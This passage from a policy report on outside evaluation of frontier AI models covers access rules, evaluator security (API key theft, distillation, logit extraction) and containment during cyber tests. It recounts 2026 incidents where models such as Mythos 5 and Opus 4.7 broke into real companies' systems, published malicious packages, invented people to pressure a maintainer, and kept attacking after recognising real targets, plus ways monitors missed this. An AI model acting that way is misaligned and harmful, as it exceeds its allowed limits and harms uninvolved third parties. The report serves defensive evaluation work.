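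None of these European or US federal instruments gives a private evaluator the right to demand access to a particular model. An evaluator gets access under Article 92 only if the Commission appoints it, and under the code only if the developer selects it.

| Instrument | Who gets access | To what | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| US memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic (August 2024) | The U.S. AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | Major new models, before and after release | No legal penalty, because the memoranda are not binding |
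| CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (May 2026) | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | NIST has announced no penalty |
| US executive order (June 2026) | The federal government | Covered frontier models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them | No penalty, because participation is voluntary |
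| White House Accord (September 2026) | Outside assessors | Whatever the company agrees to provide | No legal penalty |
| UK AISI's testing | UK AISI | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | UK AISI has no regulation to enforce |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The Commission and the experts it appoints | Whatever suits the evaluation, up to weights, source code and employee-level access | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; in urgent cases, possible interim measures |
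| EU Code of Practice, before release | Qualified external evaluators whom the developer appoints | "Adequate" access, information, time and resources | The signatory has to justify the missing evaluation to the AI Office, which can investigate |
| EU Code of Practice, after release | Independent evaluators whom the developer selects under published criteria | The most capable released version, its chains of thought and a version with the fewest safety measures, free of charge | The signatory breaks its commitment, and the AI Office can ask how it complies with the Act |

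## Protecting credentials, model endpoints and confidential information

An evaluator's access gives thieves another route to the model. A developer may guard its own servers well and still lose confidential information through an evaluator's laptop, cloud account or shared folder.

Hurel and colleagues tried to map these risks and match them with controls. They drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of frontier developers, and held three online workshops in late 2025. They considered only closed models and private evaluators, so their results do not cover a regulator's access. Both Google, which supported the work, and the evaluators who took part, such as Conrad Stosz of Transluce, have an interest in how people judge these risks.

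### Seven risks and their controls

The table lists the seven risks and the main controls that Hurel and colleagues propose, with the responsible party in brackets.

| Risk | What happens | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy of the model | Systems that do not let files out (developer); session logs, staff screening and data destruction clauses (both) |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model | Interfaces limited to the task and review of query patterns (developer); a ban on logging data to train a copy (both) |
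| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a backdoor | None listed |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards with crafted prompts or hidden instructions | Sandboxed fine-tuning (developer); time limits on attack testing and agreed rules for disclosure (both) |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive information gets out through a human or technical error | Tools that detect data leaving (developer); security training and a duty to report incidents (both) |
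| Credential compromise | Someone steals an evaluator's credentials and uses them | Multifactor login, hardware security keys and minimal permissions (developer); monitoring and a security assessment before access begins (both) |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the authorised period and someone exploits it | Automatic expiry (developer); regular checks and offboarding procedures (both) |

A developer that protects its model's weights perfectly could still lose much of their value through distillation, in which a thief sends the model a very large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's API.

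Manipulation affects everyone who later uses the altered model, whereas a safety bypass ends with the session because a jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. It is therefore odd that the taskforce lists no controls specifically for manipulation. An obvious one is to let evaluators modify only a separate copy, which the developer never releases and deletes after the test.

Stolen credentials and leftover access matter mostly because they can lead to the other five risks. Hurel and colleagues also discuss weaponisation, the use of a model to cause real harm, but treat it as a possible outcome of the seven risks.

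Most of the real cases cited come from outside AI evaluation. In August 2025, for example, attackers stole access tokens from Salesloft's Drift chatbot and used them to take large volumes of customer data from Salesforce, a business software service. Such cases are a fair warning to evaluators, but they don't show how often evaluators lose credentials or confidential information.

The taskforce makes the developer responsible for every technical control, and the developer and evaluator jointly responsible for nearly all the others. It assigns none to the evaluator alone. This understates the evaluator's role, because a developer can require a hardware key at login but cannot stop a tester from pasting an API key into an insecure app.

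### The access–risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues then rate each risk for each type of access. They count six types in their summary and seven in the main text, and their matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data.

"High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps an attacker, and "low" that its contribution is indirect or limited. These are the ratings for two of the rows:

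| Risk | Query access | Read access to internals |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated |
| Safety bypass | High | Medium |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated |

Query access is rated high risk for safety bypass, because a jailbreak is itself a query, and medium risk for model theft, because it allows distillation. Many evaluators are supposed to find jailbreaks, however, so in their case a working jailbreak does harm only if it leaks outside the team. Testers with a helpful-only version of the model also have fewer safeguards to bypass.

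Read access to internals rates high for theft because anyone who can read the weights can copy them, and high for accidental exposure because a badly configured cloud folder could expose a weights file or the model's architecture. But this row covers both weights and activations, which carry quite different risks. An evaluator who receives a few activations through an API has no weights file to lose, so a developer that cited the "high" rating to refuse such a request would be applying it to a much safer kind of access.

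The ratings are expert judgements informed by research, public incidents and the workshops, not measured frequencies. Hurel and colleagues call them "indicative". A high rating does not mean that a theft is likely, or that it would do more damage than a risk rated medium.

The matrix also has gaps. One row covers access to the tools and connections around a model, including API credentials. Hurel and colleagues elsewhere link this type of access to credential compromise, but the matrix doesn't rate that risk for it. A developer using the matrix as a checklist could therefore overlook credential compromise, one of the most common ways to lose control of access to a model.

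### An API key from issue to revocation

A developer that gives an outside evaluator access to an unreleased model should issue a separate API key to each named tester, so that it can trace misuse to one key and cancel that key without stopping the whole test. The evaluator has to decide who needs a key, screen those people and tell the developer when someone leaves. Multifactor login protects the account that creates the keys but not keys already issued, because an API key normally works for whoever holds it.

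The developer then limits what each key can do. Each key should work only for the agreed model, and the developer's server has to check this on every request. Keeping the endpoint (the web address that receives requests for a model) secret is a poor substitute for this check.

In April 2026 a small group in a private Discord chat reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model, on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's location using information about Anthropic's past practices that had leaked after a hack of Mercor, an AI training startup. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained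 access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model*. An evaluator's systems could provide the same route, although the contractor was not an evaluator, as far as these accounts show.

Limits on what access may be used for are harder to enforce. A contract can forbid everything except the agreed test, and an interface built for that test can block some other uses. But a request for hacking advice may look the same whether it comes from a cyber evaluator or from a criminal with a stolen key. Caps on request rates and spending at least restrict the damage.

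The evaluator is mainly responsible for storing the key. It belongs in the harness's settings, outside the sandbox, on a machine that the organisation manages. METR (2026) disclosed that one of its researchers had put a key on a personal cloud server that was reachable from the internet. The researcher was running AI agents there in an app written largely by an AI model. The app was behind a Google login, but a flaw in the app silently switched the login off. An attacker found the server, and METR suspects they did so by searching public lists of newly registered web certificates.

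Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that an attacker prompted an agent to reveal a METR API key, then used it for three weeks and consumed credits worth about $600,000. The key gave access only to public models, and the researcher involved had no access to METR's most sensitive data or credentials. Keeping access to those separate was probably METR's most important precaution.

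Logging should have revealed the theft much sooner, but METR's researchers routinely generate heavy traffic, so the attacker's use looked much like theirs. METR also had free access to the models, so it saw no rising bill. In its published update, reported by The Stack, METR said its staff had grown used to strange rate-limit errors, many of them spurious.

METR could not cap spending on its free-credit keys. The stolen credits averaged nearly $29,000 a day, so a cap of $5,000 a day would have limited the loss to about $105,000. Only the developer could have offered such a cap, but the evaluator could share a rough timetable of its planned tests so that the developer could investigate heavy traffic on days when no tests were scheduled.

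A developer can log which key connected, when, from where and how much it was used without keeping the test questions. These logs would reveal many stolen keys, but they would not show what a tester had asked the model to do. The developer may reasonably want more detailed logs for a model with reduced safeguards.

Rotation means replacing a key at regular intervals. The developer issues each new key and the evaluator installs it. Weekly rotation might have shortened METR's three-week theft to one week, but not if the attacker could still enter the server and read the new key. The attacker had added their own login key to keep that access, so an evaluator has to secure the machine before changing the key.

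Credentials should expire automatically, because people forget old accounts. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an intruder obtained 29 AI provider keys in October 2026 from Comet, the company behind the evaluation platform Opik. The intruder started with an API key from an inactive account without administrator rights, then exploited a flaw in Opik's settings for AI providers. An AI provider noticed unusual activity and alerted Comet. In the nonprofit's case, the developer should set each key to expire after the agreed four weeks and decide on any extension separately.

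The developer can revoke a key within moments, but only if someone reports the problem, so the contract should require prompt notice and name someone to contact who is available at weekends. The evaluator has to find every copy of the key. After the theft, METR revoked the researcher's access, rotated credentials, wiped the laptop and alerted the developer. It later added spending alerts wherever it could.

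An evaluator that tests models from several companies may hold keys to all of them, which makes it a more attractive target than its size suggests. On 16 October 2026, attackers exploited a similar concentration of keys at OpenCode, a coding tool that manages its users' AI provider credentials. Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026) reports that OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack. If so, the thieves used the stolen credentials to copy models as well as to avoid paying. Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, recommended using a separate key for each project and setting spending caps with the AI provider.

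### Secrets in the evaluator's own files

Evaluators hold valuable information even when they have no access key. Their transcripts may contain a jailbreak, instructions for a dangerous procedure or the raw reasoning of an unreleased model. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation data, although it is less sensitive overall than the model weights.

METR came close to leaking confidential data in spring 2026. Its public transcript viewer exposed an interface for querying the underlying database, and a bug could have let an outsider reach unpublished evaluation data. Someone had also mistakenly loaded sensitive model data into that database. After an independent researcher reported the flaw, METR took the query interface offline and paid a reward.

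Attackers were already targeting METR, which had been warned about them in early May. They used AI agents to try stolen passwords, scan new services and phish staff. METR thinks they wanted money and may have sought access to frontier models. They probed the faulty interface but apparently did not find the bug. METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems.

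That separation addresses the basic mistake of keeping public and confidential material within reach of the same software. An evaluator can also hold less material, for example by storing only the passages that support its findings, encrypting them and deleting the rest on an agreed date. However, deletion makes it even harder to check a disputed result once access to the checkpoint has ended. One compromise would be to leave an encrypted archive with the developer and give the evaluator the right to consult it, although the developer would then hold the evidence against its own model.

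Deleting confidential data also doesn't erase what evaluators remember. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who works for several developers could inadvertently carry know-how from one to another. Separate teams would reduce this risk, but a nonprofit with three specialists in a subject can hardly form a separate team for every client.

### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers copies of LLaMA, then a frontier model, without restricting access to the underlying data and software. The full model, including its weights, soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

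Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure, but it also fits their definition of model theft, so some of the categories overlap. The exposure was accidental on Meta's part, though whoever put the files on BitTorrent presumably did so deliberately.

Meta had approved the recipients, but it could not recall the files from every computer that had downloaded them. If a researcher had used the model through an API instead, Meta could have ended that person's access by revoking their key. The leak is a strong reason not to send weights to evaluators, but a much weaker reason to refuse them deeper access that leaves the weights where they are.

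### Deeper access without the weights

Under structured access, the evaluator examines the model through a controlled interface. For instance, to build the kind of probe described earlier, an evaluator could upload a set of honest prompts and a set of deceptive prompts. The developer's server would run the model on both, record the activations, train the probe and return its accuracy. The evaluator could then submit new prompts and receive a score for each. The weights and raw activations would stay on the server.

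The interface still has to limit what it returns, as log-probabilities illustrate. In the last step of a typical language model, a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, becomes a list of scores, *s*, one for each token in the vocabulary. The model does this by multiplying *h* by a fixed table of weights, *W*:

*s* = *Wh*

The vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, while *d* is only a few thousand. However many prompts an evaluator sends, the lists of scores can vary in at most *d* independent directions. Someone who collects the full lists for more than *d* varied prompts can count those directions to learn *d*, an architectural detail that companies often keep secret. They can also use the lists to recover *W*, up to an unknown linear transformation. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who extracted this kind of information from a commercial model.

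This attack recovers one layer of the model, which is far from a working copy. The developer could make the attack much harder by capping the number of requests and returning scores only for tokens that the evaluator names. These limits would barely affect an evaluator who wants the probability of a single "yes", because that measurement doesn't require the full list of scores.

Limiting how much data an evaluator can send out makes model weights harder to steal. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, copying it would take nearly three years. The limit offers little protection against distillation, because the text answers used to train another model take up little space.

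The main drawback of structured access is that the developer decides which operations the interface offers. An evaluator who thinks of a new experiment during a test may have to wait for an engineer to add the operation it needs. The evaluator also has to trust that the server ran the right model and returned the real results.

Working on site, on the developer's machines, lets the evaluator explore more freely, while the developer can supervise the work and control what leaves the premises. Charnock and colleagues list precautions from other industries, including rooms for reading documents, escorts and a ban on wireless connections from outsiders' devices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests that only part of an audit team might see the most sensitive material, on site and under a restrictive NDA. It also suggests having an AI system summarise information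 too sensitive to share directly.

Developers have begun to allow on-site work. METR spent six days at OpenAI in August 2026 to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. But METR was studying an incident, and six days would be short for most tests of a new model. On-site work also requires the developer to supervise and the evaluator to travel, and it cannot stop people from remembering what they saw.

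Secure enclaves could reduce the need for trust. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's operator. A test could work like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program and on what it may output.
2. The enclave produces a signed record that identifies the program it has loaded. Both parties check the record.
3. The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends in its encrypted test.
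4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

The evaluator tests the model without seeing its weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. If the parties have also agreed on a digital fingerprint of the weights, the evaluator can confirm which model it tested. An ordinary API does not allow this check.

Charnock and colleagues think such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently, and become easier to operate, before anyone can rely on them at scale. They say the same of zero-knowledge proofs, which could let a developer prove that a result came from a particular model without revealing the weights. An enclave also suits a fixed test much better than open-ended research, because the parties have to approve the output in advance. If they approve too much, the results could leak the model. Attackers may also be able to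 infer secrets from side channels, such as a processor's timing or power use.

Of these methods, developers have used APIs the most, usually to let evaluators prompt less restricted models and read the replies. Outsiders have barely begun to use white-box methods on closed models. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits, and consider the upper two not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At the top level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. For now, even evaluators with fairly deep access have to trust some of what the developer tells them.

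### Whether security justifies narrow access

Hurel and colleagues write that developers' sensitivity to risk has made them conservative about access. Some of that caution is reasonable because evaluators are often small organisations, and METR's experience in 2026 confirms that attackers have noticed them. A government with a capable intelligence service might find a nonprofit easier to break into than a frontier developer. Stolen weights would also remain dangerous for years, and nobody could revoke them.

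Brundage and colleagues reply that companies in other industries routinely share sensitive information with financial auditors, potential buyers, product-testing laboratories and penetration testers, who break into a client's systems to find weaknesses. Penetration testers are probably the closest comparison. They finish a job with a list of working attacks, much as safeguard testers finish with a list of working jailbreaks, but companies still hire them because criminals might otherwise find the same flaws.

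The comparison is limited because a leaked audit file mainly harms the company that owns it and its investors, while a leaked model without safeguards could harm people who had no part in the arrangement. The older industries also have accredited firms, insurance and long experience of what goes wrong. Charnock and colleagues argue that the benefits of wider access may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already volunteer for outside tests. This is weak evidence for deeper access, because most companies volunteered for shallow access.

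The incidents are weak evidence for narrow access. METR lost a key to public models, which any paying customer could use. The Discord group reached Mythos through a contractor's environment, and no one has reported that it obtained weights or activations. Refusing log-probabilities to evaluators would not have prevented either incident, but better control of keys and endpoints might have prevented both. So few outsiders have had white-box access that the lack of thefts does not show it is safe.

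The comparison with other industries is strong enough that developers should have to justify refusing most access requests. If an evaluator asks for the probability of a few named tokens, limiting the number of queries removes most of the risk, and "security" is a poor reason to refuse. Raw activations and gradients justify more caution, and the developer could reasonably insist on a restricted interface or on-site work. Developers should refuse nearly every request for a copy of the weights, because few tests need one and the copy could leak, as LLaMA's weights did.

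Hurel and colleagues recommend that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The developer would need to name the risk it is worried about and the missing control, so that the evaluator can try to put that control in place. Some evaluators could not afford to do this. A university group, for example, might know more than anyone else about a particular danger but lack managed laptops, round-the-clock monitoring or a security officer. A room at the developer's office or a locked-down computer on loan would help such a group more than a long list of requirements.

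## Containing a model during an outside test

In a cyber test, the model may also attack someone who has no connection with the test, and protecting keys better does not reduce this risk. The evaluator tells the model to break into a computer system, gives it tools and leaves it to work for hours, often with the developer's classifiers switched off. Unless the sandbox is sealed off from the internet, commands aimed at the test's fictional companies can reach real ones.

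Cyber tests also make this more likely, because a model does well on them by persisting and finding ways around obstacles. Evaluators run these tests many thousands of times, so even a rare mistake will probably happen eventually.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic worked hard on its own security but, by its own account, overlooked the security of evaluations, especially outside ones. It generally reviewed a sample of transcripts after a test finished. Partners must now meet its requirements for the test environment before they run a pre-release model without cyber safeguards.

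### The tests at Irregular

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test through a previously unknown software flaw and reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI ran the test itself. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar incidents.

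Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems during a test in an environment that Irregular provided. Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

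The most serious incident, in Anthropic's view, involved Claude Opus 4.7. Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website's domain. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another test, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its target, so it scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

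Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, which it found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident from that set, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January. This brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January incident, and might have taken longer if it had not been preparing for an outside review.

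Other developers' models reached real systems in the same way. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. The model had also found and used credentials for operating the site. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* names Irregular as the testing firm in a case involving Meta as well.

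A case involving Google may not belong with these. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* mentions a breach by Google's Gemini in May, which Google took about four months to confirm. ITPro's list of Irregular's cases does not include it, so it may have come from a different test environment.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single evaluation scenario. This explanation fits the Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases, which both began with a coincidence of names, but it fits Anthropic's account less well because Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Irregular also puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations but doesn't give the total number of incidents or simulations. The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack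 companies* (2026) reports computer scientist Alan Woodward's complaint that Irregular's ambiguous wording made several compromises sound like one. The Blaze is a partisan outlet, but the mismatch with Anthropic's account gives the complaint some support.

### The test at UK AISI

In a test in late July 2026, UK AISI gave models internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. The test compared a new cyber range, a simulated network that models practise attacking, with an existing one. Seven models were tested on the two ranges, in 122 runs overall.

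In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action on the live internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was careful.

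The activity began on 25 July. UK AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and stopped the runs within about an hour. Later that day it disabled access to the models for all users and briefed the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The agents did not break out of UK AISI's sandboxes, as Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also notes. They did not need to, because the approved configuration already included internet access. A check of the network against its specification before the test would have found that the two matched.

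### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first count comes to one run in about 23,500, and UK AISI's to one in 12. The two organisations counted different things, so the gap does not mean that UK AISI's test was nearly 2,000 times as dangerous.

| | Anthropic's July review | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 141,006 cyber evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access | 122 runs of one evaluation on two ranges |
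| Runs with an incident | 6 | 10 |
| What counted as an incident | Unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems | Any action on the internet beyond the test's limits, including failed attempts |
| Internet access | Open by mistake in the affected runs | Open on purpose |
| What the developer or evaluator told the models | That they had no internet access | Which networks to attack, but not how to use the internet |
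| How the reviewers searched | An AI-run search that missed some transcripts | Automated scanning of the full set, with expert analysis |

The biggest problem with the rate is the number of runs used to calculate it. Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, but has not published how many of them had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, for example, the rate among those runs would be 0.6%. Adding the fourth incident would not make the rate more accurate, because it came from transcripts outside the original 141,006.

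The two counts also use different definitions. Anthropic's standard required a successful break-in, and UK AISI's count would probably be much lower by that standard because the most serious attempts it included failed.

Even UK AISI's own rate is hard to apply elsewhere. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their combined 44 runs. The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Sol, for instance, used an access token that another company's model had left exposed. The ten runs with incidents are therefore weaker evidence than ten independent runs would be.

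### What went wrong

The misconfigured network explains Irregular's incidents but not UK AISI's, which involved a configuration error in the task prompts. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits.

The network error at Irregular was hard to notice because the work was split between two companies. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it had no internet access, but that depended on the machines Irregular provided. Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic's review. Either could have found it by trying to load an outside website from the test machine, but each seems to have assumed that the setup matched the prompt.

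Neither set of prompts gave the models adequate limits. Anthropic's prompts did not restrict where Claude could look for the flag. UK AISI's prompts listed some systems as off limits but gave no rules for using the internet. UK AISI had not thought such rules necessary for models with alignment training.

Nobody was monitoring the tests closely enough to stop a run in time. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so anyone alerted would have had hours to respond. UK AISI's security team did respond quickly, but only because a system that wasn't built to supervise the test flagged one agent's traffic as unusual. UK AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough.

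### The models' own conduct

In July, Anthropic thought its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been misinformed about the internet, so they had some reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

On 31 August, Anthropic still blamed operational security but added two alignment failures. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted evidence that they were on the real internet in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based solely on what Claude said about them.

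Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support this change. Anthropic took the outputs the model had received during the software-package incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. This suggests that the model could recognise the evidence but usually did not while pursuing the task.

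Anthropic also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to publishing the package, adding stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of these replays, up from 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, the same share as before. It stopped using the original route only when it was told unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

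Mythos 5 was even harder to stop after an attack had begun. In October, Anthropic published similar replays of UK AISI's open-source incident. According to Infobae, an explicit warning about harm to real people, inserted before the attack, reduced the chance that the model would attack from 83% to 13%. Once it had begun attacking, it stopped voluntarily in 2% of replays, and explicit proof that it was dealing with real developers raised this to 5%.

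Mythos 5 may be an unusually bad case. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models started the same attack in 0% to 13% of replays. But the problem extends beyond Anthropic's models. UK AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

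These experiments are limited because Anthropic edited the transcripts, used another model to simulate some results and relied on AI graders to classify the behaviour. Replays that begin partway through an attack may also make the model seem more likely to persist than it would be in a fresh run. Still, the August explanation is better supported than the July one, because a false belief does not explain why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was a real company, or why evidence changed what Mythos 5 wrote about its situation without changing what it did.

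Anthropic also believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is the more useful finding for evaluators, who can close a network connection before their next test but cannot retrain the developer's model.

### Anthropic's conditions for partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of pre-release models after the incidents. It had resumed them by 31 August, when it published its conditions for partners. The conditions don't apply to customers of safeguarded models such as Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the company had also suspended some higher-risk training environments while it improved its sandboxes and monitoring.

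By default, the model must run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access except to the model's own API. This rule would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, and UK AISI's too if UK AISI had accepted the default. It might not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, in which the models escaped from an environment that OpenAI had already tried to isolate.

API keys for the model have to stay outside the sandbox. A model that could read its own key and reach the internet might start more sessions of itself on a machine that the evaluator does not monitor. This failure differs from the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI, which were not caused by stolen model keys.

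Before each evaluation, the partner checks that the sandbox has this configuration. At Irregular, this check would have revealed the open connection before the first run.

The partner should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox, first by analysing its configuration and then by trying to escape. People supervise this closely and instruct the model to stop and report if it escapes. The sandbox should have no internet access during the attempt and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox. Testing the sandbox this way is the condition most relevant to the Hugging Face attack, because a supervised model might have found the unknown flaw first. But a few failed escape attempts are only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure, and Anthropic suggests testing at length when the evaluation will involve hundreds or thousands of runs.

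Next, the partner confirms that the model can solve the task in principle. Anthropic's internal research model began scanning outside systems when it could not reach its target, and UK AISI's faulty prompts made a legitimate solution look impossible. A working task would have removed that pressure but would not have been enough, since some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. It would also help to give the model a way to give up, as the early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it could not abort its task.

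Every prompt has to state the scope, meaning the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think that anything it can reach is simulated. Opus 4.7 might well have obeyed such an instruction, because it attacked much less often in replays with clues that the attack was unauthorised.

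A model may stop following an instruction given only at the start of a 30-hour run. Anthropic tested this by inserting a reminder of the scope shortly before Mythos 5 took a harmful action.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The harness could repeat the scope at regular intervals, or before any command that uses the network. This would add little overhead, but a 10% failure rate immediately after a reminder is far too high for reminders to replace a sealed network.

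Finally, the partner has to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run. The monitor, which can be another model or a set of rules, needs a definition of the test's scope. If the model goes outside that scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run. This could have cut short the incidents at Irregular and UK AISI. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents.

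Monitors that rely on the model's reasoning are easier to mislead. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after a run. It missed the Mythos 5 software-package incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

Another difficulty, according to Irregular, is that the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is supposed to carry out. Suppose one run in 10,000 goes out of bounds, and a monitor catches every such run but also raises a false alarm in 1% of the others. Staff will see about 100 false alarms for each real incident and may stop taking alarms seriously. In a sealed sandbox, evaluators can simply treat any traffic that doesn't go to the model's API as a violation, whatever the reason for it. They can't use this rule if they allow internet access.

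The conditions don't specify how Anthropic will know whether a partner has kept to them. A commitment to check the network would not have helped at Irregular if each company had still assumed the other was doing it. A better arrangement would name the person who runs the check and require them to send the developer the result before every test.

SC Media's commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* suggests that clients should also be able to find out later whether their runs used a faulty configuration. The evaluator would need to record each run's software version and settings, and who approved them. With such records, Irregular could have searched for every run with the open connection as soon as someone discovered it. Anthropic would not have had to rely on an AI search of transcripts that missed the January incident.

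### What OpenAI, Irregular and UK AISI changed

When OpenAI announced its review of third-party testing on 4 August, it also promised to bring together national AI institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to improve shared practices. OpenAI set no firm deadline, and it is unclear what the review has concluded. The review covers many of the same subjects as Anthropic's conditions, so evaluators who test both companies' models would benefit if the companies agreed on one set of rules.

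Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual review of what models do during tests, and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to document each test's setup and assumptions with its customers, which would address the misunderstanding with Anthropic. It also wants to recheck fictional company names before each run, because somebody may have registered a matching domain since the last one. Irregular has promised a white paper on safe cyber evaluations, and OpenAI intends to take part.

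These changes will take time, and Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation that involves thousands of simulations or more. A developer that wants careful checks of the sandbox, the task and the company names will have to allow more time.

UK AISI is adding the fine-grained network controls it already used in other evaluations to its cyber ranges. Staff have to justify internet access for each test, whereas the ranges previously had it by default. UK AISI is also introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that UK AISI has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access, which is stricter than the controls it announced in August.

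METR is due to review both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and runs for eight weeks at first. The agreement lets METR examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it. UK AISI was still settling the scope of METR's review of its incidents when it published its report. METR also did an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties. That result is only modestly reassuring, because Anthropic's first search missed an incident.

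### The US government's shared practices

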